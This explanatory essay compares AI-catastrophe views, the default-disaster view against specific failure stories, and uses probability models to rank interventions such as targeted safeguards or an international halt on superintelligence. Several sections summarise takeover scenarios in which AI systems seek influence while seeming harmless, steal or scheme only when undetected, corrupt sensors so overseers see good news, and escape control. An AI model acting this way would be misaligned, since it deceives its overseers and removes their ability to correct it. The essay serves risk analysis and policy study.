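# How a default-catastrophe view and a specific-stories view lead to different AI safety interventions

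## The two views of AI catastrophe

Many people who study AI think that future systems could kill most of humanity or permanently take control of the world from it. Some of them expect catastrophe by default if sufficiently powerful AI is built, unless a great deal goes right. Others expect catastrophe, if it comes at all, to come through a few particular chains of events that researchers can describe in advance and perhaps interrupt. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk of a 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI, objects to praising the book merely for drawing attention to the risk, because even mildly different stories of AI takeover suggest substantively different research and policy agendas.

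### Terms

The default-catastrophe view is the belief that building superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe unless many things go right. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Older texts often use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a looser term for a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Writers who expect AGI to cause catastrophe usually assume that its abilities would soon far exceed human level.

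The specific-stories view is that most of the risk lies in a few chains of events that can be described, and that things probably go acceptably outside them. A path is a chain of events that ends in catastrophe, and a story is a path that someone has written out step by step. A threat model is a more exact account that specifies who or what causes a harm, by which steps and with which capabilities. "Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen" is barely a story. It becomes a threat model once someone specifies which groups, which laboratory steps they can't currently manage, and what an AI would have to be able to do to help them.

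Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. Scheming means an AI system hides misaligned aims so it can pursue them later. For example, it might behave well in every test because it expects fewer restrictions once testing ends.

### Survival as the narrow target

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) argued that most possible outcomes end in ruin and only a narrow range end in survival. He put ruin at more than 90 percent likely within our lifetimes. He was answering people who thought he saw catastrophe as the narrow range, and who could not understand his confidence that humanity would end up in it. Ruin is "disjunctive", a term from logic, if any one of many failures is enough to cause it.

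He argues from what he calls a toy model, a list of about fifteen things that must go right. Some concern the state of the world. There must be a way to use early, alignable AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. That organisation must have enough time to build, align and deploy AGI, which very likely requires that nobody else can build AGI for several years or that all its competitors are cautious and friendly. Governments must also not block the effort through clumsy intervention.

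Other items are technical. Alignment researchers must have a central role in developing AGI. They must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and work on it productively. They need a lot of time unless they can build on one another's results or the problems take few sequential steps to solve. Much of this work must succeed without an actual AGI to study, unless the world can delay deploying a misaligned one until the research is complete.

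The rest concern the organisation. The first teams with AGI have to care about alignment in the right way, and their managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under immense social and time pressure. Staff have to notice warning signs, and may need high standing among their colleagues. The team must not split up or leak the technology or the insights behind its lead, since a longer lead could give it three years to work out alignment instead of six months.

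Soares acknowledges that these requirements are not independent. A good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. Correlation matters even more. If each of ten requirements had a 70 percent chance of being met, the chance of survival would be about 3 percent if they were independent, but 70 percent if a single underlying factor settled all ten. Soares grants that survival is likelier than the product of the separate chances. But he identifies the underlying factor as humanity's general competence and rates it low, citing the US federal government's response to COVID-19, when it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. His confidence therefore depends more on this judgement about institutions than on the number of requirements. A reader who expects governments and companies to become much more competent about AI than they have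 been about other things can accept every requirement and still reject the 90 percent figure.

A commenter on the post called titotal also pointed out that Soares's list never states that an early misaligned AGI would succeed in defeating humanity, though his conclusion needs this. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that human scientific ability is an accidental side effect of evolution and should be easy to exceed. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that needed about 72 hours of self-play to outdo 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go. Bensinger called this a strong hint and not a proof, which seems right, since Go has fixed rules and the physical world has to be investigated by experiment. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues for the missing step disjunctively, saying that AI has many separate advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability,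 and that each alone would let it quickly outperform humans at science and engineering.

Soares left deliberate misuse out of his figure because he thought that people who had overcome all the other obstacles would probably be reasonable enough to handle it. So most of the failures on his list are different ways that somebody could end up deploying a powerful misaligned system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Soares later took the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage quoted by Lawfare, they write that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the course of the technology is hard to foresee, but it is easy to predict that the people who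 build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. The thesis is conditional, leaving open that nobody builds such a system or that techniques and understanding change a great deal first. MIRI wants nobody to build one. *The Problem*, a statement of its position, calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development, and proposes an international agreement to halt it.

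### Catastrophe as a story

Other researchers have tried to describe failure as a sequence of events. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told two stories meant to replace the stock image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

In the first scenario, civilisation goes out "with a whimper". Machine learning finds strategies by trying many and keeping those that score well, so it works best where success is easy to measure. It is easier to measure reported crime than actual crime, and reported satisfaction than how good people's lives are. As institutions hand over more decisions, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors end up with advisers who persuade them that their money is having an effect. For a while people notice such problems and fix the measures. Eventually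 the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and require machine learning too, which again relies on something easy to measure. A state that slows this process falls behind economically and militarily. People may never agree that things have gone wrong.

The second story ends "with a bang". Training keeps policies, or learned ways of choosing actions, that score well. A policy that seeks influence will score well because good performance is a good way to gain influence. If developers favour systems that seem harmless, an influence-seeking system does best by seeming harmless. Such systems remain useful and inoffensive until society can no longer recover from many of them failing at once. At a moment of weakness, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems go wrong, others follow, and people cannot get rid of the influence-seeking systems that remain. Christiano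 did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He found it very plausible that this would happen by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would happen almost always even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Two years later he wrote a fuller story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). "Outer" alignment concerns whether developers train for the right objective, as opposed to whether the AI adopts it. In this story AI systems come to run factories, investment and weapons procurement, and people can judge them only by results. In early accidents, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while corrupting the communications that would have reported it. Developers fix each fault by penalising fraud once it comes to light, and they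 add auditors of auditors and hundreds of cameras. The result is a vast system for ensuring that nobody ever reports a problem. In the end the machines seize the sensors and data centres, feed them images of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano described this as a world in which alignment is somewhat harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expects. A reader can change one assumption and see what follows. For example, if the AI instead has some unrelated goal and performs well only to gain power later, Christiano thinks there are more technical ways to avoid catastrophe, but extra sensors help much less.

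Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, starts nearer to the present in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes. In his story, customer-service AIs give false information and unsafe advice. Companies train them out of it, the incidents become rare, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety. Later, AIs that do research fake data to make their algorithms look better, and AIs that trade steal money through security holes. Companies again penalise the incidents they catch, and they catch fewer over time. But because AIs are penalised only when caught, one that used to steal at every opportunity learns to scheme, though Karnofsky does not use the word. It steals only when nobody will ever find out, and perhaps waits for a chance to join other AIs and disempower humans.

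In the rest of Karnofsky's story, one employee asks for a pause, and another responds with a chart of falling incidents and a warning about competitors. AIs come to manage drone fleets and company finances. Attempts to interpret the AIs' internal workings suggest that many are seeking power, but experts dispute the findings, and it is too late by the time many people demand a halt. Karnofsky can match remedies to particular steps in this story. Better alignment research would give the worried employee a measure to propose that is easy to adopt, and standards that bind every company would address the concern about competitors.

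Neither Karnofsky nor Christiano claims that his stories cover every danger. Karnofsky adds catastrophes that could happen even if alignment turns out to be easy, such as an authoritarian government stealing a leading model and entrenching itself, and he guesses that there are many more. Christiano wrote in 2019 that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he told an audience that he could cut almost every element of his account and some risk would remain. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, went further in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post. He doubted that any single story, however broad, could account for most of the probability of catastrophe, and suggested others, such as AI-powered persuasion that drives everyone effectively insane. Christiano replied that some of Dai's cases were factors that make his own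 story worse and that the rest were separate problems.

In the same discussion, Christiano gave a reason why the two camps picture failure so differently. His median outcome was that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. People who expect things mostly to go well will find near misses the most realistic failures, and these have detailed plots in which catastrophe is almost averted. For people who expect things to go badly, the most realistic failure is total and needs little plot. Scenario writing remains common. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) works through possible catastrophes partly because a measure against one may worsen another. For example, restricting access to the strongest models could reduce some risks but concentrate power further.

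### Success with modest effort

Karnofsky has also argued that humanity might avoid an AI takeover without doing anything very impressive. He puts the chance of avoiding one above 10 percent even if the communities devoted to existential risk hardly grow in size or influence and produce no surprising breakthroughs.

Karnofsky divides the problem in two. First, developers have to build safe AI of roughly human ability. This could be extremely hard or nearly trivial, depending on unknowns such as how accurately they reward good behaviour. Simple measures might be enough, such as AI "watchdogs" that argue that other AIs are dangerous, with people checking a random sample of the arguments. Then someone has to stop less careful groups from deploying dangerous systems. By that point, safe AIs could outnumber unsafe ones and do much of the work by improving alignment methods, finding convincing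 evidence of danger or fixing security flaws. Karnofsky expects all of this to be done badly but thinks it could still help, as a mosquito net full of holes does.

Karnofsky answers three main objections: AIs may become too powerful too quickly, they may develop ambitious misaligned aims even at human-level ability, and a misaligned minority may win because attack is easier than defence. He considers each plausible but less than 50 percent likely. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if each had a 40 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one held would be 78 percent. That is still consistent with Karnofsky's claim, which is only that the odds of survival are not negligible and that effort changes them. Soares's figure implies a less than 10 percent chance of survival after everything people are likely to try, whereas Karnofsky puts the chance above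 10 percent even if people try rather little.

### Between the ends

*Defusing AGI Danger* (Xu, 2020) placed such differences on a spectrum. "Disaster by default", at one end, is the suspicion that AGI will almost certainly go badly unless there is an ironclad reason to think otherwise. "Alignment by default", at the other, is the belief that the first thing developers try has a reasonable chance of going fairly well. Xu cited Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, who put the chance that the first attempt simply works at about 30 percent. Xu also argued that breaking individual stories of catastrophe is more useful the closer one is to believing in alignment by default.

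Most people who have given numbers fall somewhere in between. Scott Alexander collected estimates in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a March 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said 2 percent and the philosopher Will MacAskill 3 percent. Christiano said 10 to 20 percent, the forecaster Eli Lifland 35 percent, and Karnofsky, on a somewhat different question, 50 percent. Yudkowsky seemed to be above 90 percent. Alexander put the average among people working on alignment at about 30 percent. These figures predate more than three years of rapid progress in AI, so they are better evidence of how much informed people disagreed in 2023 than of what any of them believes now.

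A single probability of catastrophe also doesn't show how many paths to it a person has in mind. Someone may put the probability at 80 percent because she expects nearly every powerful AI to scheme, and see no other serious danger. Her estimate is close to Soares's, but a reliable test for scheming should reassure her much more than him, because it would address only some of his worries. Someone else may agree with Wei Dai that there are many ways to fail, but think each is so unlikely that the total risk is modest. Karnofsky is a mixed case. He wrote one of the most detailed stories, and he also thinks disaster is likely by default if developers keep using today's training methods until they reach very powerful AI, without specific countermeasures.

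## How the shape of the risk changes what an intervention is worth

The number of paths a person expects, and how likely she thinks each one is, determine how much she gains by closing one of them. Suppose that several paths could end in catastrophe, with probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pn. Suppose also that they are independent, so that knowing whether one has happened gives no information about the rest. Humanity survives only if it escapes every path, and the chance of that is the product of the chances of escaping each. The total risk R is what remains:

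R = 1 − (1−p1)(1−p2)…(1−pn)

A path ends in catastrophe only if all its steps happen. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Soares's disjunctive model with "conjunctive" ones, in which disaster requires several conditions at once. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI is conjunctive, with six conditions. Real risks can mix the two forms. A path whose three steps have chances of 50, 50 and 40 percent has a 10 percent chance overall, which is one of the p's in the formula. Preventing any one step reduces the path's chance to zero. Adding steps to a path makes it less likely, while adding paths makes catastrophe more likely, so estimates of the total risk can differ widely depending on whether people count steps or paths.

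The formula also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, another entry on the forum, makes the same assumption about existential risks. Someone who considers a permanent dictatorship less bad than extinction would have to give paths to dictatorship less weight.

### Two invented cases

In an imaginary world that fits the specific-stories view, there are three paths to catastrophe, with probabilities of 10, 3 and 2 percent. In another that fits the default-catastrophe view, there are ten paths of 20 percent each. These numbers are only illustrative. In both worlds, people can either remove one path completely, choosing the most likely if the paths differ, or take a broad measure that halves the probability of every path. A slowdown that gives everyone more time might be such a measure.

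| | Paths of 10%, 3% and 2% | Ten paths of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk at the start | 14.4% | 89.3% |
| After removing one path | 4.9% (down 9.5 points) | 86.6% (down 2.7 points) |
| After halving every path | 7.4% (down 7.1 points) | 65.1% (down 24.1 points) |

In the three-path world, removing the largest path is the better choice, and a broad measure would have to cut the risk from every path by about two-thirds to match it. In the ten-path world, a broad measure only has to reduce the risk from each path from 20 percent to about 18 percent to match removing one path completely. People working on one path at a time would have to remove more than five paths to do as well as a broad measure that halves the risk from all ten.

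A person's view of the risk affects which interventions they rank highest. Someone who holds the specific-stories view looks for the most likely path to catastrophe and the experts who can block it. On the default-catastrophe view, a person looks for something that acts on all paths together, and the most obvious candidate is not building the technology.

### Partial progress

Measuring in percentage points makes targeted work look less valuable in the second world than it is. Removing a path of probability p multiplies the chance of survival by 1/(1−p), whatever the other paths are, so removing a 20 percent path always multiplies it by 1.25. In the ten-path world, removing the first path raises the chance of survival from 10.7 to 13.4 percent, and removing the last raises it from 80 to 100 percent. The first gain is small only because nine other paths remain.

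Measures reinforce one another, so blocking one path to catastrophe is worth more if other people are likely to block the rest. Someone with the default-catastrophe view can reasonably object that a particular safeguard is far from sufficient, but that doesn't make it worthless, because its value depends on what else happens.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Adam Elga worked through a case with two risks. Cutting one risk by a small amount raises the overall chance of survival by that amount times the chance of surviving the other risk, so the same cut is worth more when it applies to the larger risk. If the chance of surviving the first risk is 80 percent and the second about 99 percent, a cut in the first adds about 24 percent more to the overall chance of survival than an equal cut in the second. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when the chance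 of surviving each risk is above 90 percent. The interactions between risks matter mainly to pessimists, and people who estimate that every risk is low can simply add up the reductions.

### A single dominant cause

The total risk can be high even when one path accounts for most of it. Suppose that one path has a probability of 80 percent and two others have 5 percent each. The total is 82 percent, not far below the ten-path world, but removing the largest path cuts the risk by 72 points, while halving the probability of all three cuts it by only 39. Someone who is pessimistic because of one dominant path should therefore want a targeted fix more than anyone else.

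MIRI's position is arguably closer to this case than to the ten-path world. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd reduces MIRI's model to three steps: people build better-than-human AI that pursues goals autonomously, those goals do not match human goals closely enough, and some kind of doom follows. He adds that neither the speed of AI progress nor the means of takeover affects the conclusion, and that even well-informed people wrongly think the model has many more parts. Soares's long list is compatible with this, since most of its entries are reasons nobody would fix the mismatch in time.

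People then disagree about whether anyone can fix the dominant cause. In the invented case, a research programme with a 5 percent chance of removing the 80 percent path lowers the total risk by about 3.6 percentage points on average, and a halt with a 10 percent chance of preventing all three paths lowers it by 8.2. If we swap the two chances of success, research lowers the risk by 7.2 points and the halt by 4.1. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore rank the remedies in opposite orders because one expects more from researchers and the other expects more from governments.

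*On thinking about AI risks concretely* describes a related disagreement from the perspective of someone who keeps asking how exactly AI would cause a catastrophe. The usual answer is an analogy to chess, in which anyone can predict that Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-ranked player, will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict how. On this view, the only solutions are to avoid building AGI or make sure it is aligned.

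The chess analogy also shows a limit of the formula, which assumes that closing one path leaves the others exactly as likely as before. If Carlsen's opponent guards one side of the board, he attacks on the other. An AI much more capable than its guards might similarly respond to better laboratory security by choosing a plan that needs no laboratory, and closing that path would then achieve less than the formula predicts. An accident can't change plans, and a small terrorist group has only a little ability to do so. Targeted safeguards should therefore keep most of their value against accidents and weak attackers. The analogy is persuasive only for people who expect the AI itself to be the attacker and to be far stronger than everyone else.

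### Paths that rise and fall together

Paths to catastrophe are unlikely to be independent, and this can greatly change the total risk. If the ten paths of 20 percent always happened together or not at all, the total risk would be 20 percent instead of 89 percent. Removing one path would then not reduce the risk, because the other nine would still lead to catastrophe in the same circumstances.

Another invented case shows the effect of a common factor, here the one Soares names, humanity's general competence. In this case, humanity has a 50 percent chance of handling AI competently. If it does, each of the ten paths has a 5 percent chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 35 percent chance. Every path still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the total risk is now 69 percent because the failures cluster in the worlds where humanity is incompetent. Removing one path lowers the total risk by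 1.9 percentage points, while raising the chance of competence from 50 to 60 percent lowers it by 5.9.

The chance that Soares is wrong about humanity's competence puts a minimum on his estimate of how likely survival is, however many problems he lists. But low competence also makes the halt that MIRI recommends less likely to work, because governments would have to negotiate and enforce it. An advocate of a halt who shares Soares's opinion of governments must also argue that stopping AI takes less competence than aligning it. That seems plausible, since inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than researchers can determine an AI's goals, but it needs its own evidence.

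The difficulty of alignment itself may also be a second common factor. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argues that "luck could be enough" should be the strong default and that people who deny it bear the burden of proof. He grants that many readers will find his picture of success vague and wishful. If alignment does turn out to be easy, as he thinks it could, many of Soares's requirements would become easier to meet at the same time, even for institutions that had not improved.

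Correlation matters for routes to safety as well as for risks. Ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each would give a 40 percent chance that at least one works. One commenter on *The Problem* doubted that long shots add up this way, because each proposed story seemed wild and its mechanism was hard to see. The doubt is strongest if the routes all depend on the same thing, such as a few spare years or a cautious leading company, because they then succeed or fail together and each additional route adds little to the first.

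### The break-even cost of a halt

A halt also has downsides, which the calculations so far have left out. It would delay whatever good advanced AI can do, and enforcing it would require money and some loss of freedom. A halt is worth having if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do, exceeds the harm the halt would do. If a halt would do a tenth as much harm as a catastrophe, it has to cut the risk by more than 10 percentage points to be worth having. A halt that halves the risk from every path meets that threshold in the ten-path world, where it cuts the total risk by 24.1 points, but not in the three-path world, where it cuts it by 7.1.

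The break-even figure depends on whose losses count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) calculated that a utilitarian who wants to maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live should accept a delay of more than 10 million years in humanity's spread into space to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. At that rate, a ten-year halt breaks even if it cuts the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Someone with this ethical view should favour an effective halt in both imaginary worlds, and can object only that it would fail or create new dangers.

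Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, his simplest model has successful AI reducing everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is about 3 percent of 1,400, then launching superintelligence increases their expected lifespan even if the risk of extinction is as high as 97 percent.

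That calculation compares launching now with never launching. A temporary halt has to be weighed against the deaths that occur during it. Mindplex puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million over ten years, which is between 7 and 8 percent of everyone alive. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end these deaths at once, an assumption that favors the case for speed. In the three-path world, a ten-year halt must cut the risk by about 7 points to break even, which is almost exactly what halving the risk from every path achieves. In the ten-path world, it needs to cut the risk by only about 0.9 points, because most of those who die during the halt would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. A belief in high risk therefore strengthens the case for a halt by reducing the expected loss from waiting as well as increasing the benefit.

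Bostrom says at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has left out the impersonal perspective, which puts reducing existential risk first, and that a full judgement would have to include it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. They disagree at least partly about ethics, so better evidence about the paths to catastrophe would not settle the matter.

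*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also arrives at a tolerable level of risk, in this case a few percent for humanity as a whole. Selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept even more, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a developer willing to run a 10 percent risk might use a new safeguard to launch earlier at the same 10 percent risk. If developers behave like that, closing one path to catastrophe leads to earlier launches instead of lower risk, unless some rule also limits when they may launch.

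### Breaking a story at its weakest step

Xu's *Defusing AGI Danger* explains how to look for targeted measures. He imagines a bomb that is about to explode near a group of people. A rescuer could reason backwards from the goal, which Xu calls backchaining. Keeping people safe requires defusing the bomb, which requires learning about bombs, which requires taking a class, and there is no time for that. The rescuer could instead ask why the explosion would hurt anyone. The timer reaches zero and activates a diode, current flows from the battery into the explosive, and pieces of metal fly into nearby, unshielded people. The rescuer could then, for example, stop the timer, break the circuit, move the people or put a barrier in front of them. Any one of these is enough if the story is complete.

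Xu then applies the method to an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which has four steps: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, these AIs will pursue large-scale, long-term goals, the goals will be misaligned, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. Xu looks for the steps most likely to be false or easiest to make false. He considers the first close to certain because of economic incentives, and the last likely for similar reasons. He breaks the middle two into six research questions, including which tasks (perhaps predicting data) an AI can do well without having goals, how to keep an AI's goals from growing in scope, and how to make alignment robust to small errors in specifying what people want.

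A supporter of a halt would target the first step, since none of the later steps can happen without it. In 2020, Xu rejected this because he thought attempts to prevent the creation of AGI were extremely unlikely to succeed. His method is to target the step that people can most easily prevent, and this doesn't in itself favour technical research over a ban.

Xu also says where the method fails. Suppose someone is told that their 1,000-line program probably contains a bug, checks the first ten lines and finds none. They should be only slightly more confident that the program works. If each line independently has a 0.3 percent chance of containing a bug, the check raises the chance that the program is free of bugs from 5.0 percent to 5.1 percent. For people who expect disaster by default, Xu writes, defusing one argument for danger is like improving security by forbidding users to choose "password"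 as their password. Reasoning backwards from a good outcome is more useful to them. The same work resembles analysing the faults that could bring down an aeroplane for people who expect things to go fairly well.

The comparison with a program is fair only if the unchecked lines are about as dangerous as the checked ones. Experienced programmers start with the lines where bugs usually are. If researchers can recognise the dangerous parts of AI development equally well, a few of those parts may contain much of the risk. The two views differ in large part over whether researchers can do this.

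Xu also warns about stories that are persuasive but wrong. Someone who fears that a ghost in the machine will rewrite its own code to remove its constraints might spend years on safeguards against AIs that edit their source code. This would answer the argument without making anyone much safer. Xu concludes that confidence in such research should be proportional to confidence that the story captures the real reason AI is dangerous.

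### Dividing effort between the two views

Most people are not certain which kind of world they live in. In the comments on Xu's post, a reader who was much closer to "disaster by default" proposed that everyone should both look for positive reasons to expect safety and defuse particular dangers, dividing their effort according to where they stand between the two views. Someone in the middle might split it evenly. Xu disagreed, replying that a person who is 80 percent confident in disaster by default should probably devote all their effort to that world.

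The best way to divide effort between two possible worlds depends on how quickly extra effort loses its value. Suppose the worlds have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and work on one is useless in the other. Let x be the share of effort that goes to the likelier world. If every hour is worth as much as the last, the expected value is 0.8x + 0.2(1−x), which is highest when all effort goes to the likelier world (x = 1). Xu compared this to guessing random digits, 80 percent of which are ones. Always guessing "1" is right 80 percent of the time, while guessing "1" at random 80 percent of the time is right only 68 percent of the time.

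The commenter proposed instead that the first hour of research produces as much as the next two, which produce as much as the next four, so that value grows with the logarithm of the hours. The best split then maximises 0.8 log x + 0.2 log(1−x). The maximum is at x = 0.8, where 0.8/x equals 0.2/(1−x). The commenter was unsure of the mathematics, but it is correct, and the best split equals the probability for any other probability too. Work by Owen Cotton-Barratt gives some support to diminishing returns in research on problems of unknown difficulty. If researchers work on many such problems in parallel, they solve the easiest first, and each further solution takes more work.

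The result depends on two conditions. First, success must be worth the same in both worlds. If the same research would achieve four times as much in the less likely world, both terms have a weight of 0.8, and the best split is half and half. Second, returns must diminish from the start, which is doubtful for a halt. A campaign that wins half the support an international agreement needs may stop nobody, so effort can be worth nothing until there is enough of it to secure the agreement. The logarithmic rule therefore suits a portfolio of research projects much better than a treaty.

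By the end of the exchange, Xu and the commenter held similar views. Xu still thought one should work entirely on the project that currently looks best. For example, a startup choosing between two products should build a first version of the more promising one and then reconsider. But he accepted that an estimate of 80 percent is rarely robust, that returns diminish, and that other projects provide information. Over time, he expected about 80 percent of the effort to go to the 80 percent project. For a field with thousands of workers, who can specialise and learn from one another, this is close to what the commenter had proposed.

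### Risks that resist listing

All of these calculations begin with a list of paths. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, came to doubt that the most likely catastrophe would appear on such a list. His earlier default scenario was close to Christiano's, but with scheming appearing sooner. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), he describes what he now considers the median way for things to go wrong, but stresses that it is not his median expectation for AI overall.

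In this scenario, developers can align AI well enough to automate most knowledge work, but they don't know how to align superintelligence reliably. Existing safeguards work tolerably. AIs scheme in small ways, developers catch many of these schemes, and no single failure seems serious enough to justify stopping. At least three companies are within six months of one another. The step to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, so humans still have real influence but are under enormous pressure.

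During that period, five dangers become serious at about the same time: war between states, large-scale misuse, a company that grows too powerful for any government to control, a country that uses its lead to seize power, and an AI that escapes everyone's control. Each actor behaves plausibly given its incentives and blames the others for the race. Hobbhahn compares the mood to Cold War tension combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. He expects one of the dangers to end in irreversible catastrophe but cannot say which.

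He finds this unsatisfying because he would prefer a single component to work back from. In practice, he concludes that the situation calls for "triage mode". If AI progresses as fast as he assumes, there is no longer time to reach a world with very low risk, only to reduce risk along the way. He has little confidence in any project without a clear route to impact within a year. He doesn't want everyone to adopt this attitude, but thinks more people should as the evidence for short timelines grows.

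The formula implies a somewhat different priority. Hobbhahn's five dangers share a cause, the speed of the race, and acting on a shared cause is usually worth more than blocking any one danger. He sees little chance of slowing the race because his scenario contains no major regulation and too little political will for drastic action, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily. A reader who believes that governments could still agree to slow the race can accept the rest of the scenario and pursue such an agreement first, since more time would make all five dangers easier to handle.

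## Banning superintelligence by international agreement

A halt stops the development of more capable general AI through a ban, moratorium or treaty. For people with the default-catastrophe view, its main advantage is that it works without anyone knowing which path would have led to catastrophe. Hobbhahn could not say which of his five dangers would turn out to be fatal, but all five become serious as companies approach superintelligence, so a halt that keeps companies from reaching it would guard against all of them.

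A halt addresses only dangers that require AI more capable than today's. Terrorists could still misuse existing models, and institutions could still let those models make too many decisions. A halt also creates a new danger, because governments might have to use force to uphold it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They want a halt mainly because misaligned AI could take over, and they consider a halt the only acceptable way to deal with that danger. They add that it would reduce the risks of war, misuse and mass unemployment, so people who don't worry about misalignment might support it too.

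They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This justifies burdensome precautions, but it doesn't show that a halt is the right one. By the break-even rule in the previous section, a halt that does a tenth as much harm as a catastrophe would have to eliminate a 10 percent risk just to do as much good as harm.

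Preferring a halt to less restrictive measures also depends on the claims that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, and that nobody can tell how much more training would produce a dangerous system. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the paper's lead author, Scher (2025), compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so should brake now. Someone with the specific-stories view might answer that tests can show roughly where the edge is. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on what an AI can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict its abilities before training it.

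### The coalition

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The halt therefore has to be global, but the draft agreement starts with these two countries because they lead in AI and could pressure the others.

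They form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and may later admit other powers. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections and maintains the technical rules. Its director-general can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other states have a reason to sign because members may not sell AI chips to non-members without special permission. Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

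The Council's consensus rule gives each of the two founders, the United States and China, a veto, even over inspections of its own territory. A member that suspects a secret data centre can request a challenge inspection. If the Council approves the request by consensus, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having both founders run their own verification with their own intelligence services, and by giving them all the information the Technical Body collects.

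A consensus rule can let a few countries block a treaty that most members want. Scher and colleagues cite the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as a precedent because one of its protocols bans blinding lasers. In November 2026, the convention's 128 members discussed autonomous weapons. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and the final text left the question open. Two countries can agree more easily than 128, but under the MIRI draft each of them would also be a judge in its own case.

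### Limits on training

The draft measures the computation used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The table also gives the time each amount would take on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, under the paper's assumptions about speed.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
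| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 73 days |

These limits are well below the compute used to train frontier models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement estimates that about 30 had passed 10^25, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using all these models, since many developers have published theirs and nobody can recall the copies. The lower limit on further training, or post-training, is meant to stop people from greatly improving them. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses that need more study, and say they set the limits low partly to allow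 for better algorithms.

A company in a member state may train a new language model with 5×10^21 FLOP without telling anyone. The training would take less than four days on 16 H100s.

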